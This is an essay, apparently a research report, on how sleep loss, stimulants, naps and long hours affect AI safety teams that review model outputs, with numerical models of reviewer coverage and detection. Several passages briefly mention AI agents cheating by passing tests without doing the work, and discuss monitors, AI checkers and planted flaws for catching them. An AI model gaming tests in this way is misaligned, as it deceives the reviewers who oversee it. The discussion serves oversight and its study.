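Suppose a researcher who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. has to be on call at 4 a.m. By the two-process equations given earlier, if she stays awake from 7 a.m. the previous day, her sleep pressure will have reached about 0.71 by 4 a.m., compared with 0.62 at her usual bedtime. If she naps from 8 to 10 p.m., it will be only about 0.53. Her circadian rhythm will be near its lowest point at 4 a.m. either way, so she will still be less alert than the lower pressure suggests.

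The prediction also depends on how long she sleeps. The body clock strongly promotes wakefulness in the early evening, so she might lie awake until 9.30 p.m. and get only half an hour of sleep. Her sleep pressure at 4 a.m. would then be about 0.66, not much lower than with no nap. A program that uses only her work schedule would give the same prediction however long she slept.

The FAA used models to set its rules for night flying. The models predicted that performance would fall substantially after a third consecutive night of work, but would stay acceptable for five nights if pilots had a two-hour chance to sleep during each one. The FAA therefore allows pilots to fly up to five nights in a row if they get that break each night.

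These models are poor guides to a long crunch if they rely on the two-process model alone, which wrongly predicts that impairment will level off after a few short nights. Newer models add a process that changes over days or weeks, but researchers have little data spanning several months to test them on. Most models also predict an average person's alertness, although people differ widely. Because researchers usually check them against reaction times, a good score doesn't show that someone will notice when her plan has stopped working.

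### India's new limits and the IndiGo cancellations

India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, announced stricter rules for pilots in early 2025. According to Sam (2026), in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*, the rules extended the official definition of night by an hour, to 6 a.m., allowed pilots at most two landings during the night, and limited many night duties to ten hours. The night-flying rules took effect on 1 November 2025.

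A month later, IndiGo, the country's largest airline, ran short of pilots and cancelled more than 1,000 flights in three days. Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA’s FDTL Rules* reports that the airline had underestimated how many crew members it would need. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported more than 5,500 disrupted flights and nearly 300,000 stranded passengers in total.

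The rules had changed pilots' hours only slightly. But a commercial pilot told the German broadcaster DW that IndiGo used its pilots to maximum capacity and could not absorb the loss of even a few hours each. The airline had no spare crew in December, despite having had most of a year to prepare, so the disruption is better evidence of poor planning than of unworkable rules.

The regulator exempted IndiGo from some of the requirements until 10 February 2026, on condition that it hired enough crew, and later fined it 222 million rupees. By February about 3% of IndiGo's crew were in reserve. When the exemption ended, the airline confirmed that it had enough staff and was following the rules, according to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Promises Disruption-Free Flights as Stricter Pilot Duty Norms Kick In* (2026).

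The full rules still don't apply across the industry. In October 2026, the DGCA extended temporary relaxations for the third time, until 31 March 2027. Sam reports that pilots may make a third night landing at certain times if they then rest for twice as long as they worked. Airlines argued that the full rules would require about 25% more pilots, at a time of high fuel prices and longer routes. Pilots' associations replied that repeated extensions let airlines rely on exemptions instead of hiring. The regulator has promised not to ease the rules after March, according to Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026), but pilots' groups were still asking it to restore the provisions on weekly rest.

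The IndiGo case shows how a duty limit can fail when an employer already uses every available hour. The limit left too few hours for the planned work, and the regulator chose to relax it. An alignment team in a crunch would face the same pressure to relax its limits, probably with no regulator to resist it. The case does not show whether the new rules made pilots less tired.

A small team also can't copy the airline's solution. IndiGo can keep 3% of its crew in reserve, but one spare person would add 20% to a team of five. The team would more realistically have to leave a few hours of everyone's week unassigned, and decide before the crunch which work to drop when somebody reaches her limit.

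### Naps

A nap can restore some alertness when people can't get a full night's sleep. The best-known test in aviation is a 1994 NASA study by Rosekind and colleagues on regular flights across the Pacific. Twelve pilots had a planned 40-minute rest in their seats during the quiet middle of each flight, while the rest of the crew flew the plane. Nine other pilots had no planned rest.

Pilots who had the chance to nap took it on 93% of occasions and slept for about 26 minutes on average. The researchers recorded brain waves and eye movements in both groups and counted brief signs that a pilot was drifting towards sleep. Over the last 90 minutes of the flights, there were 34 such signs in the nap group and 120 in the group with no chance to nap. In the last half hour, which included landing, there were none in the nap group and 22 in the other group. The naps did not remove the sleep debt that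 pilots built up over several days of flying, and the study did not test their judgment.

Longer naps can help people through several days with little sleep. Van Dongen and Dinges describe 13 men who spent 88 hours in a laboratory with a two-hour nap every 12 hours. Their lapses on the PVT rose far less than those of men who stayed awake throughout. But the naps gave them only four hours in bed a day, so a schedule that works well in a three-day emergency could do serious harm if kept up for several months.

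The men also performed badly just after waking, especially from night-time naps late in the experiment. Naps of about ten minutes may avoid this sleep inertia and still help a little. Someone who might have to make an urgent decision could take a nap that short, or a longer one if a colleague covers for her until she is fully awake.

### Three hours in bed after a sleepless night

A team that has worked through the night on an incident may want to sleep for a few hours before deciding what to do next. A French experiment published in 2026, *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, tested how much this helps. Forty adults stayed awake for 40 hours, then spent three hours in bed, and eight the following night. They took the same tests at ten each morning.

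In the easiest test, volunteers released a mouse button whenever a picture appeared. In the next, they released it only for pictures of one colour. The hardest test reversed the colour rule and also required the picture to meet a second condition, such as showing a living thing.

Errors increased on all three tests after the sleepless night. Three hours in bed brought them back to normal only on the easiest test, while eight hours did so on all three.

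In the paper's detailed results, average reaction times after three hours in bed were still slower than at the start and did not differ clearly from those after the sleepless night. These results do not support the abstract's claim that three hours in bed restored reaction times, or the inference that speed recovers before accuracy. People who have had three hours' sleep may therefore be both slow and inaccurate.

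The researchers also modeled each choice mathematically as a gradual build-up of evidence until there is enough to act on. On the hardest test, volunteers took in evidence more slowly after both the sleepless night and the three-hour night. After the three-hour night, they also acted on less evidence than when rested. This combination would be worrying in someone deciding whether an AI model is safe, although the test involved only 16 quick responses to pictures.

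The experiment had no comparison group that slept normally, so repeating the tests could have affected the results. Its volunteers had also missed only one night of sleep. Their complete recovery after eight hours is good news for a team that usually sleeps well, but people who have slept too little for weeks may need much longer.

### Caffeine and modafinil

Caffeine blocks the brain's response to adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven trials of caffeine in people from military backgrounds who were short of sleep. Most doses were between 200 and 400 milligrams, roughly the amount in two to four cups of coffee.

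The table gives caffeine's average benefits in standard deviations, with the range of plausible values for each. It also shows each average as the percentage of people on placebo whom a typical person on caffeine would outperform. This would be 50% if caffeine had no effect.

| Type of task | Average benefit | Plausible range | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance and reactions | 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.96 | 77% |
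| Complex thinking | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.93 | 71% |
| Military tasks, such as shooting and running | 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.71 | 67% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that caffeine helps vigilance most. The averages fit that view, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

The result for complex thinking is also less relevant to judgment than it sounds. It depends largely on how quickly people finished a learning task or solved logic problems, and people can make bad decisions quickly. In one of the pooled trials, caffeine helped soldiers who had been awake for 22 hours engage targets as fast as when rested, but it did not make their shots more precise. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Stepan and colleagues in which caffeine improved volunteers' PVT scores but did little for their ability to keep their place in a series of steps, as a reviewer does with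 a checklist.

The seven trials had only 181 participants in total, nearly all men. The real number may be smaller, because two of the trials may have counted the same men. Both list 20 men with the same average age who took the same doses at the same times.

Caffeine may stop helping after a few nights of short sleep. In a 2017 experiment, Doty and colleagues limited 48 people to five hours in bed a night for five nights and gave them either 200 milligrams of caffeine twice a day or a placebo. The caffeine group did better at first, but after three nights it no longer outperformed the placebo group. Regular coffee drinkers may also respond less to caffeine, and taking it late in the day can shorten the next night's sleep. Caffeine is therefore more useful for one bad night than as a routine way to cope with short sleep.

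Modafinil is a prescription drug for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day. Some armed forces have used it to keep pilots awake. A particular concern is that it may make people overconfident. In the 1997 experiment mentioned earlier, Baranski and Pigeau kept 41 people awake for 64 hours and gave them modafinil, an amphetamine or a placebo. Modafinil improved their performance, but it also made them overestimate how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after a dose. With only about 14 people in each group, the experiment gives reason for caution but doesn't prove that modafinil usually makes people overconfident.

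Stimulants may also fail to restore good judgment. In 2012 Killgore and colleagues reported an experiment in which 54 people stayed awake for 44 hours and then took caffeine, an amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. The stimulants made them more alert, but no better than the placebo group at avoiding the losing decks in the Iowa Gambling Task. A researcher who feels sharp again after taking a stimulant may therefore still be slow to learn from bad results, and her colleagues could easily miss this because she would no longer look tired.

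### Sleeping more beforehand

People can also prepare for short nights by sleeping more beforehand. In the experiment described earlier, people who spent ten hours in bed each night for a week coped better with the following week of three-hour nights. Arnal and colleagues (2015) found that fourteen men had fewer lapses of attention during a night without sleep if they had spent almost ten hours in bed, instead of their usual eight, on each of the previous six nights.

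Researchers disagree about whether the body can store sleep. Many people are slightly short of sleep in ordinary life, so the extra hours may only make up for sleep they have already lost. The practical advice is the same either way, but in that case people who already sleep enough would gain little. Both experiments mainly tested attention, not judgment, and neither followed people for more than about two weeks. Extra sleep might help a team through the first bad week of a crunch, but nothing suggests that it would help in the third month.

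### What can wait until morning

The evidence for these remedies is much stronger for alertness than for judgment, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Alertness | Judgment | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short nap | Improves | Little evidence | An hour or two, perhaps longer |
| Two-hour nap every 12 hours | Declines much more slowly | Little evidence | About three days |
| Three hours in bed after a missed night | Recovers partly | Errors persist on harder rules | Tested only the next morning |
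| Caffeine | Improves | Faster reasoning, but no clear gain in decisions | Hours, and less after several short nights |
| Modafinil | Improves | No clear gain, and possible overconfidence | Hours |
| Extra sleep beforehand | Declines less | Little evidence | Up to about a week |
| Eight hours in bed after one missed night | Recovers | Errors return to normal on harder rules | Until the next short night |

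A researcher who has to watch a misbehaving model at 4 a.m. has good reason to drink coffee, or to nap while a colleague takes over. She may also have to pause the model immediately, and she can resume it later if she was wrong. But neither coffee nor a nap makes her fit to decide that the model is safe to release. If that decision can wait, she should get a full night's sleep first or leave it to someone who has had one.

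## How hard are AI safety teams working, and what does their work demand?

Most public information about working hours at AI companies comes from journalists' interviews, and little of it concerns safety staff. It gives a rough idea of how long some people work but includes almost nothing about how much they sleep.

### Ninety-hour weeks

*AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, Wall Street Journal, October 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. According to *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, PYMNTS's summary of the article, many of them said the pace had worn them down but that they chose to work those hours. A researcher at Google DeepMind said the work had no natural stopping point.

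These figures describe an unusually busy group. *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (JL, 2025), a blog post that reprints part of the article, reports that the pace was concentrated among people who improve the core models or build them into products. *Overwork is so back* (Axios, 2025) adds that such hours seemed limited to a small set of highly paid experts. People who test models for safety may work just as much or much less.

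TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (August 2026) relayed a BBC report in which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes that took more than 90 hours a week. One former OpenAI employee, who left in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, going in at weekends to catch up or to make sure nothing had broken. Most of the people the BBC quoted were anonymous, and neither company responded to its questions. People who agree to talk about overwork may also have had worse experiences than their colleagues.

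If the hours are accurate, they leave little room for sleep. Someone who works 90 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has about three hours a day for everything else, and someone who works 100 has less than two. The closest measured comparison is the Boston hospital trial, in which interns who worked about 85 hours a week slept an average of 6.6 hours a day. But those interns regularly worked through the night, which AI researchers may seldom do, so their sleep is only a rough guide.

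Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May 2026, gave one of the few accounts that mention sleep. He told the BBC that after Google moved processors and memory to AI projects, its internal systems failed more, and engineers often had to work through the night to fix them. His sleep has improved since he left. TechSpot cites him as an example of strain among people who don't build AI models.

The most direct report about safety staff concerns the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to a Korean article by 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several employees had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intense testing before model releases and how fast the technology was spreading and improving. Several such cases may be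 normal for an organisation of that size, and people can be very stressed without being short of sleep.

Still, the report suggests a way that developers' long hours could spread to the people who check their work. Testers can't finish until the model is nearly ready, and by then the company may already have chosen a launch date. If development runs late, the testers have less time for the same number of tests.

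### From writing code to checking it

AI has also changed what people do during those hours. According to TechSpot, Anthropic says Claude can work on its own for seven hours on some tasks. As models do more work, people have more of it to check.

Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 minutes a day rereading her own code. If AI tools let her produce 20 times as much, rereading it all at the same speed would take almost seven hours a day. She would have to choose which parts to read herself, and skip the rest or leave it to other AI models.

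Missed errors matter more in reviewing than in writing. A faulty line from a tired engineer may crash the program or be caught by a reviewer, but if a tired reviewer misses it, there may be nobody after her to catch it, and she gets no sign that anything went wrong. The artillery teams described earlier neglected this kind of work first, because nobody objected when they skipped it.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, still need checking because they sometimes cheat. For example, an agent may pass a test without doing the work the test was meant to check.

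Careless review is harder to detect when cheating is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in one run out of 200. A reviewer who approved every run without reading any would be right 99.5% of the time, so neither she nor her manager would have much reason to suspect that she had stopped checking. If the agent cheated in half its runs, someone would probably notice the careless review within days.

The tired students in the Berlin experiment checked a machine's answers carefully, but they knew which readings would show that an answer was wrong. Someone reviewing an AI agent's research may have to work out what cheating would look like.

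### A forecast of researchers working in shifts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional AI company. By April 2027, the company's best model does more in a day than people can double-check in several days, so the company uses an older model to help supervise it. This keeps the human workload manageable, but the older model is less capable than the one it supervises.

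By June of that year in the scenario, AI has made research on algorithms ten times as fast. Most of the company's staff can no longer contribute anything useful, though the best researchers still help decide what to study. These researchers wake each morning to about a week's worth of new progress. To keep up, they work longer and longer hours and take shifts around the clock. They know they are burning themselves out, but they also know these are the last few months in which their work will matter.

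AI 2027 is a forecast, so it can't show how real staff would behave. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When the forecasters published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for the kind of AI it describes, although their median forecasts were somewhat later. That July they pushed back their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half.

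Longer hours would not solve the problem in the scenario. Suppose one day of AI work takes three eight-hour days to check. A researcher who works eight hours can check a third of it, and one who works 16 hours can check two thirds. Both have to judge what to leave unchecked, and the second has to do so after a much longer day. Shifts would give everyone time to sleep, but some people would have to sleep in the daytime, against their body clocks, and each change of shift would require a handoff.

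### More tasks and fewer breaks

AI tools may also make work more tiring. From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees that paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. They observed people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews. They described their early findings in the Harvard Business Review in February 2026, in an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

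Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began to write code with AI, and engineers then spent more time correcting it. Engineers gave much of this help informally, in chat messages or quick conversations at someone's desk. An alignment team that counted only its scheduled reviews could easily overlook this work.

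People also worked during their breaks. They sent prompts at lunch, in meetings, or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. This rarely felt like extra work, but some later noticed that time off no longer refreshed them. Many ran several AI tasks at once and often switched between them to check the results. As everyone got faster, they expected one another to work faster still, relied more on AI and took on even more work.

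The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused. Ranganathan and Ye warn that overwork can impair judgment and lead to errors, but their article reports no measurements of either and nothing about sleep.

A larger analysis by ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer use, is consistent with their account. It compared the working days of 9,140 office workers, and Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that days were up to 90 minutes longer for people who used AI. But ActivTrak measured the span of the day, which can grow with little extra work, as when someone sends one prompt before breakfast and another after dinner. The people who used AI may also have been busier to begin with.

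In a blog post about the Berkeley study, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that the findings match his own experience. He says he often runs two or three projects in parallel with AI, and that after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone. He also knows people who are losing sleep because they can't resist adding another feature with "just one more prompt".

Switching between tasks is a particular concern for reviewers, because someone who supervises five agents might interrupt herself every few minutes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, notes that earlier studies found task switching makes people less productive. In the experiment on interruptions described earlier, people who had not slept lost their place in a series of steps about twice as often as rested people.

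### Losing the ability to spot dead ends

Nathan Lambert helps build the Olmo language models. In *Burning out*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that as he gets more burnt out, his prose gets worse and he loses his ability to spot technical dead ends. He also thinks working too hard pushes people towards narrower and less creative approaches.

Lambert's experience resembles Harrison and Horne's marketing game, in which sleep-deprived players kept repeating decisions that had already failed. But he is one person judging his own work, and he builds models rather than checking their safety. He is also writing about burnout, which can occur without short sleep. Personal accounts like his may miss the worst cases, because a researcher who keeps following a dead end without realising it would have no reason to write one.

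Lambert also explains why it is hard to take time off from this work. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, had two or three separate steps when ChatGPT appeared. Teams now produce many versions of a model, merging some and splitting others, and a few people have to keep track of it all. Lambert has moved from ordinary research to a role something like technical lead, in which he tries to foresee problems and goes wherever the risk is greatest.

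A person in that role is hard to relieve, like the headquarters staff who slept least in the army exercises. An alignment team with someone like this would need a second person to follow the same work from the beginning, even if that seems wasteful while both are available.

### Which abilities does each task need?

To apply the experiments on sleep loss to an alignment team, we have to judge which abilities the team's tasks require. No one has tested this on alignment researchers, so we inferred the second column of the table. The last two columns show what researchers have measured in other people, mostly with much simpler tasks.

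| Task | Abilities it probably needs (inferred) | After one or more missed nights (measured) | After several short nights (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test results | Sustained attention | Many more lapses | More lapses, in some groups rising for two weeks |
| | Belief updating | Less weight on new evidence in one of two experiments | Less weight on new evidence, but no clear fall in accuracy |
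| Judging a safety case | Following an argument | Little change after one night, large declines after three | Lower scores in one small field trial |
| | Foreseeing problems | Little evidence | Fewer problems listed |
| Deciding on release | Weighing risks | Conflicting results | Conflicting results |
| | Changing course | Severe failures in small studies | No clear harm after a week |

Suppose a new model passes 97 of 100 safety tests, and the three failures all involve the same tool. The researcher who reads the results needs attention to notice that pattern. She then has to update her beliefs by deciding how much the failures should lower her confidence in the model. The evidence that short sleep impairs attention is much stronger than the evidence that it impairs belief updating.

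A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer has to follow the argument and also think of what it leaves out. Following it resembles the critical reasoning test on which Harrison and Horne's volunteers did as well without sleep as when rested. Thinking of omissions is more like the task given to Norwegian naval cadets, who listed about a quarter fewer tactical problems when short of sleep. A tired reviewer might therefore confirm that every step of the argument is sound and still overlook a danger it leaves out.

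Error monitoring probably matters less here, because it detects slips, not flaws in an argument.

A team deciding whether to release a model must compare the risk of harm with the drawbacks of delay, and sometimes abandon a launch that colleagues have worked towards for months. People who have been up all night may struggle to abandon it, but the team usually has days to decide, so its members can sleep first. They may not have that chance if a model misbehaves at night and they must decide at once whether to shut it down.

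Most experiments on sleep loss tested people alone, but several people would normally discuss a release. Discussion could correct one person's mistake or make everyone more confident in a shared one. Ranganathan and Ye suggest a "decision pause", in which a team must hear at least one counterargument before it finalizes a major decision. Nobody has tested whether this helps tired people. An alignment team could ask someone who has slept well to write the counterargument before hearing the others' views.

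## Is it worth working longer hours when the decisive period is short?

Long hours are easiest to justify when the work will soon be over. Anna Salamon, who had worked on AI risk since about 2008, considered how far this reasoning applies to that problem in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). She argued that skipping sleep may make sense in a five-hour emergency but not in a year-long one.

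Salamon also thinks it matters how well people understand the problem. Firefighters outside a burning building know roughly which actions will help, so they can reasonably exhaust themselves on those. People who understand their problem poorly can't tell which abilities they will need later, so she advises them to protect general ones, such as alertness, curiosity and the ability to learn.

An alignment team does both kinds of work. When it runs an established set of tests on a new model, it knows what to do, and working through a weekend might get that done sooner. It has much less to guide it when it asks whether those tests would reveal the dangers that matter.

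### If the period really is short

Buck, a commenter on Salamon's post, defended longer hours, though he was very unsure. He suggested that some people are worth hiring for alignment work only if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week. Such a person might do the most good by trying to work that much, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field permanently. The case is stronger if work done now is worth more than work done later, when many more people may want to help.

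The length of the decisive period matters. Suppose someone works 60 hours a week and burns out after 20 weeks, having worked 1,200 hours. A colleague who works 40 hours a week needs 30 weeks to reach the same total, so if the period lasts 25 weeks, the person who burned out has worked more hours. If it lasts a year, the colleague has worked 2,080 hours and is still working.

Salamon agreed with Buck that if a single engineering project were all that mattered, and only for a year or two, people working 60 hours a week would probably produce more than people who stopped at 35. But she didn't think that described the situation in 2022, because she expected AI to take longer and experienced staff to become more valuable. In 2009 she had told herself she needed to work hard for only five or ten years, because by then she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later, she still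 thought her contribution mattered.

In a real crunch, the point about having more time would carry less weight, but her other main argument would still apply. She thinks alignment work is subtle and requires people to notice when what they are doing no longer makes sense, then backtrack even if they lose face. Apart from brief sprints, she expects people who average 35 hours a week to do this more than people who average 60. She had no measurements to support that. The closest evidence is that people who miss a night's sleep struggle to abandon a failing plan, but someone can work 60 hours a week without missing any sleep.

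It is also hard to know whether the period will be short. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post by a writer known as Val, argues that alarm helps people trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, constant alarm leaves them exhausted and in just as much danger. One commenter replied that people should rest more now and sprint harder as the end approaches. That would be good advice if people could tell when the end was near, but Salamon warns that claims of urgency often spread because people pass them on without thinking them through.

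A team could limit the damage from a wrong guess by setting an end date before it starts a sprint. After four weeks, say, everyone would return to normal hours unless somebody made a new case for continuing.

### Do some people work best at 60 hours a week?

People who defend long weeks don't necessarily want anyone to sleep less. In the discussion of Val's post, a commenter called 70 hours a week reasonable for people who feel good doing it, and allowed nine hours a day for sleeping and getting ready for bed. On those figures, work takes up two thirds of the remaining time. The commenter also pointed out that rest has to improve people's work by more than the hours they give up are worth.

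Another commenter claimed that people can get more done by working very long weeks for about 12 weeks, after which the long hours become counterproductive. The defender of 70-hour weeks, who had worked that way for much longer, didn't believe this, but neither of them gave data.

*Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, a post on the Effective AltruismForum, takes the more flexible view that teammates who do their best work at a sustainable 60 hours a week should work 60, and those who do it at 40 should work 40. This is sensible if people know which group they belong to, but people often misjudge even how long they work. According to Fortune's *How many hours should you be working* (2011), the sociologist John Robinson compared people's estimates with their time diaries and found that those who claimed 70, 80 or more hours a week had logged fewer than 60 on average. Someone who says she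 does her best work at 70 hours a week may therefore be working fewer than 60.

Enjoying the work can also make long hours feel easier than they are. In his Interconnects essay on burnout, Nathan Lambert compares building language models to rowing at university, when training 20 hours a week alongside full-time study could feel easy because he loved it. He also thinks AI researchers should learn from athletes about the value of rest. Motivation can't always make up for severe sleep loss. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making crisis*, a trade article about the experiment in which number rules reversed without warning, reports that volunteers couldn't use feedback effectively however much they wanted to choose well. They had been awake for 62 hours, though, which is much harsher than working a 60-hour week.

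General rules are no more reliable than personal impressions. Lynette Bye's *How Long Can People Usefully Work?* begins with confident but contradictory theories, such as that nobody should work more than eight hours a day and that 12 hours is fine. It also quotes the writer Cal Newport's claim that novices can manage about an hour of intense concentration a day and experts rarely more than four. If he is right, a longer day adds only easier work, and a team should save its best four hours for its hardest judgments.

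### Reading more or catching more

A simple model with invented numbers can show when longer hours would help a team of reviewers. In the model, AI systems produce 150 research results a day, and 2% of them, or three a day, have a serious flaw. A rested team has time to read only 120 results and catches 80% of the flaws in them. A tired team works longer and reads all 150, but catches only 65% of the flaws.

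Of the day's three flaws, an average of 0.6 are in the 30 results the rested team doesn't read. It misses a fifth of the other 2.4, or 0.48, so 1.08 flaws a day get past it in total. The tired team reads every result but misses 35% of the flaws, so 1.05 get past it. It has worked many more hours, and almost as many flaws get through.

The share of all flaws that a team catches is its coverage (the share of results it reads) multiplied by its detection rate (the share of flaws it catches in what it reads). Longer hours therefore help only if

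new coverage ÷ old coverage > old detection rate ÷ new detection rate

Here coverage rises by a factor of 1.25 and the detection rate falls by a factor of about 1.23, so the team detects slightly more by working long hours. If the tired team's detection rate were below 64% instead of 65%, it would detect less than a rested team. A team that already reads everything can't increase its coverage by working longer.

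Longer hours may also increase coverage by less than expected. In the munitions factory Pencavel studied, a 29% longer week raised output by about 14%. If reviewers' coverage also rose by 14%, their detection rate could fall only from 80% to about 70% before they caught fewer problems overall. Reviewing research is very different from machining fuses, so this example shows only how sensitive the answer is to the gain in coverage.

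The rested team could also do better by choosing what to skip. If it can recognise lower-risk results, so that the 30 it leaves unread contain 0.3 flaws instead of 0.6, only 0.84 flaws a day get past it. That is a bigger improvement than the tired team gained from its extra hours, but it depends on judging the risks well.

### One long evening or 30 long weeks

In the model, the tired team checks everything less well, including what it reads in the first hour of the morning. That would not be true of a single long day. Suppose a rested team reads its usual 120 results, then stays late to read the other 30 and catches only half the flaws in those. Just 0.78 flaws a day would get past it, fewer than if it had left those 30 unread.

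Extra hours become a problem when they make people work worse the next day. *Stop Working So Hard* (2016), a blog post on overwork, accepts that weekly output keeps rising well past 40 hours if errors and other side effects are ignored. But it argues that these side effects matter and that the effects of overwork build up from week to week.

Suppose the long-hours team starts with a detection rate of 80% and loses one percentage point a week, while a rested team stays at 80%. The long-hours team catches more flaws each day until week 16, when its rate reaches 64%. After that it catches fewer each day, and by week 32 the rested team has caught as many in total. If the long-hours team loses four points a week instead, its daily advantage ends after four weeks and the totals are equal after eight.

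Nobody has measured the real rate of decline. It probably varies between people, and it might slow down after a while. A team would also struggle to measure its own rate. It would need to test each schedule on roughly 140 flaws to have an 80% chance of telling apart a schedule on which people catch 80% of flaws and one on which they catch 65%, and most people would meet fewer flaws than that in a crunch.

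A total count of flaws also doesn't show when they get through. If the long-hours team's catch rate falls by one percentage point a week, the two teams have caught the same number of flaws by week 32, but the long-hours team now catches only 48% of the flaws it reads. If the decision to release the model comes at the end, the team will make it in its worst condition. Long hours are therefore safer early in a crunch, as long as people have time to recover before the most important decisions.

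### A second reader

Tiredness does more damage to double-checking than to a single check, as in the earlier example of two reviewers. Suppose each team doubles in size, so that a second person reads everything the first has read. If the two readers miss flaws independently, a rested pair misses 20% of 20%, or 4%, of the flaws in what it reads, while a tired pair misses 35% of 35%, or about 12%. The table shows how many flaws get past each team a day.

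| | Rested team | Tired team |
|---|---|---|
| In results nobody read | 0.60 | 0 |
| Read but missed, one reader | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| Read but missed, two readers | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Total, one reader | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Total, two readers | 0.70 | 0.37 |

With two readers per result, the tired team does better overall, even though each tired pair is three times as likely to miss a flaw. Nearly all the flaws that get past the rested team are in the 30 results that nobody read. The rested team does better only if unread results have to wait, in which case 0.10 flaws a day get past it, compared with 0.37 for the tired team.

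A team that rests but lets work through without reading it may therefore be no safer than an exhausted one. In the ROSTERS hospital trial, errors rose after doctors' shifts became shorter, which is a reason not to cut hours without also cutting the work.

The figures for two readers are probably too optimistic for both teams, because colleagues with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

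### Rest when nobody can take over

Small teams find it hardest to follow this advice. They may have nobody to relieve a tired reviewer. One person may be the only one who understands an important test, and explaining it to someone else takes hours. The leader may also seem too important to send home.

Staggered rest can help without new staff. If five people each work five days a week but take different days off, three or four of them are at work each day. Staggering also gives the team a better chance of pairing a tired reader with a rested one. In the model, such a pair misses 7% of flaws, compared with 12% for two tired readers. During an overnight incident, half the team could go to bed immediately so somebody is fresh in the morning. The drawbacks are more handoffs and fewer days when everyone can talk.

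Time off only works if the team can manage without the person who is away. A commenter on *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work* says some software companies make people take holidays partly to test this, and suspects that leaders are harder to cover for than engineers. Before a crunch, an alignment team could send each member away for a week without a phone and note every question that nobody else could answer. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk on planning for AI emergencies, Tegan Maharaj makes the related recommendation to always have a working human backup.

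Irreversible decisions need a rested person, and Cohen's experiment suggests that one good night's sleep may not be enough for a tired person to recover. It would be safer to keep one person rested throughout. She would work normal hours, take no night calls, and have the authority to block a release.

If four people work 60 hours a week and a fifth works 40 so that she is rested enough to object to bad decisions, the team has 280 hours instead of 300, a loss of about 7%. She would still need to follow the work closely during the day, or she would know too little to object. Passing the role to someone new every week would work badly, because each new person would start it already short of sleep.

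Someone with no stake in the launch date should set the team's rules on rest. People on short sleep often don't notice how impaired they are, and a team trying to meet a launch date will tend to find reasons to make exceptions. A board member or safety committee could limit working hours and decide when to waive the limit. For example, the team could exceed the limit without permission for the first 24 hours of an emergency, but need outside permission after that. This would fit Salamon's distinction between emergencies that last hours and those that last months.

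Training more people helps only if it starts early. If a new reviewer needs eight weeks to learn the work and takes up ten hours a week of a colleague's time, training her uses 80 hours. If she then does 40 hours of useful reviewing a week, the team is ahead after ten weeks. Hiring her would help in a six-month crunch, but in a two-month crunch the team would be better off without her. The team can avoid this problem by hiring her before the crunch.

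The team could also slow the work to a pace that people can check. In the model, that means producing 120 results a day instead of 150. Six months of work would then take about six weeks longer, which is a serious delay if a rival is close behind. But the team could let through results that it can easily reverse, and hold back only those that would influence a release or the training of the next model. An alignment team usually can't impose such delays on the rest of a company, so it needs an agreement with management before the pressure starts.

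### Could AI do the checking while people sleep?

One objection is that much of this may be unnecessary, because an AI checker doesn't get tired. It could read all 150 results overnight and list suspected flaws by morning. That would remove the main argument for long hours in the model, that people can't read everything in a normal day.

AI could also spare people some night calls. A monitor could automatically pause a misbehaving model at 4 a.m., and a researcher could decide in the morning whether to restart it. False alarms would waste a few hours of computing time, but that is usually worth it to let someone sleep. This doesn't work if pausing the model is dangerous or the monitor fails to detect the problem.

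People would still have to decide how far to trust the checker. Suppose it passes 140 of the 150 results each day, and those 140 contain an average of 0.3 missed flaws. A rested reviewer who reads a random 20 of them each day, and catches 80% of the flaws in those 20, will find one about every four weeks. In a crunch, the team might replace the checker before she finds any.

Planting known flaws gives a faster answer. If the team hides 20 in a day's results and the checker finds only 12, the checker is clearly missing flaws. Finding all 20 would be less informative, since the team can plant only the kinds of flaw it has thought of. A checker built from a model similar to the one that did the research may also share its blind spots. If the team is unsure whether its models pursue the intended goals, it may have the same doubt about the checker.

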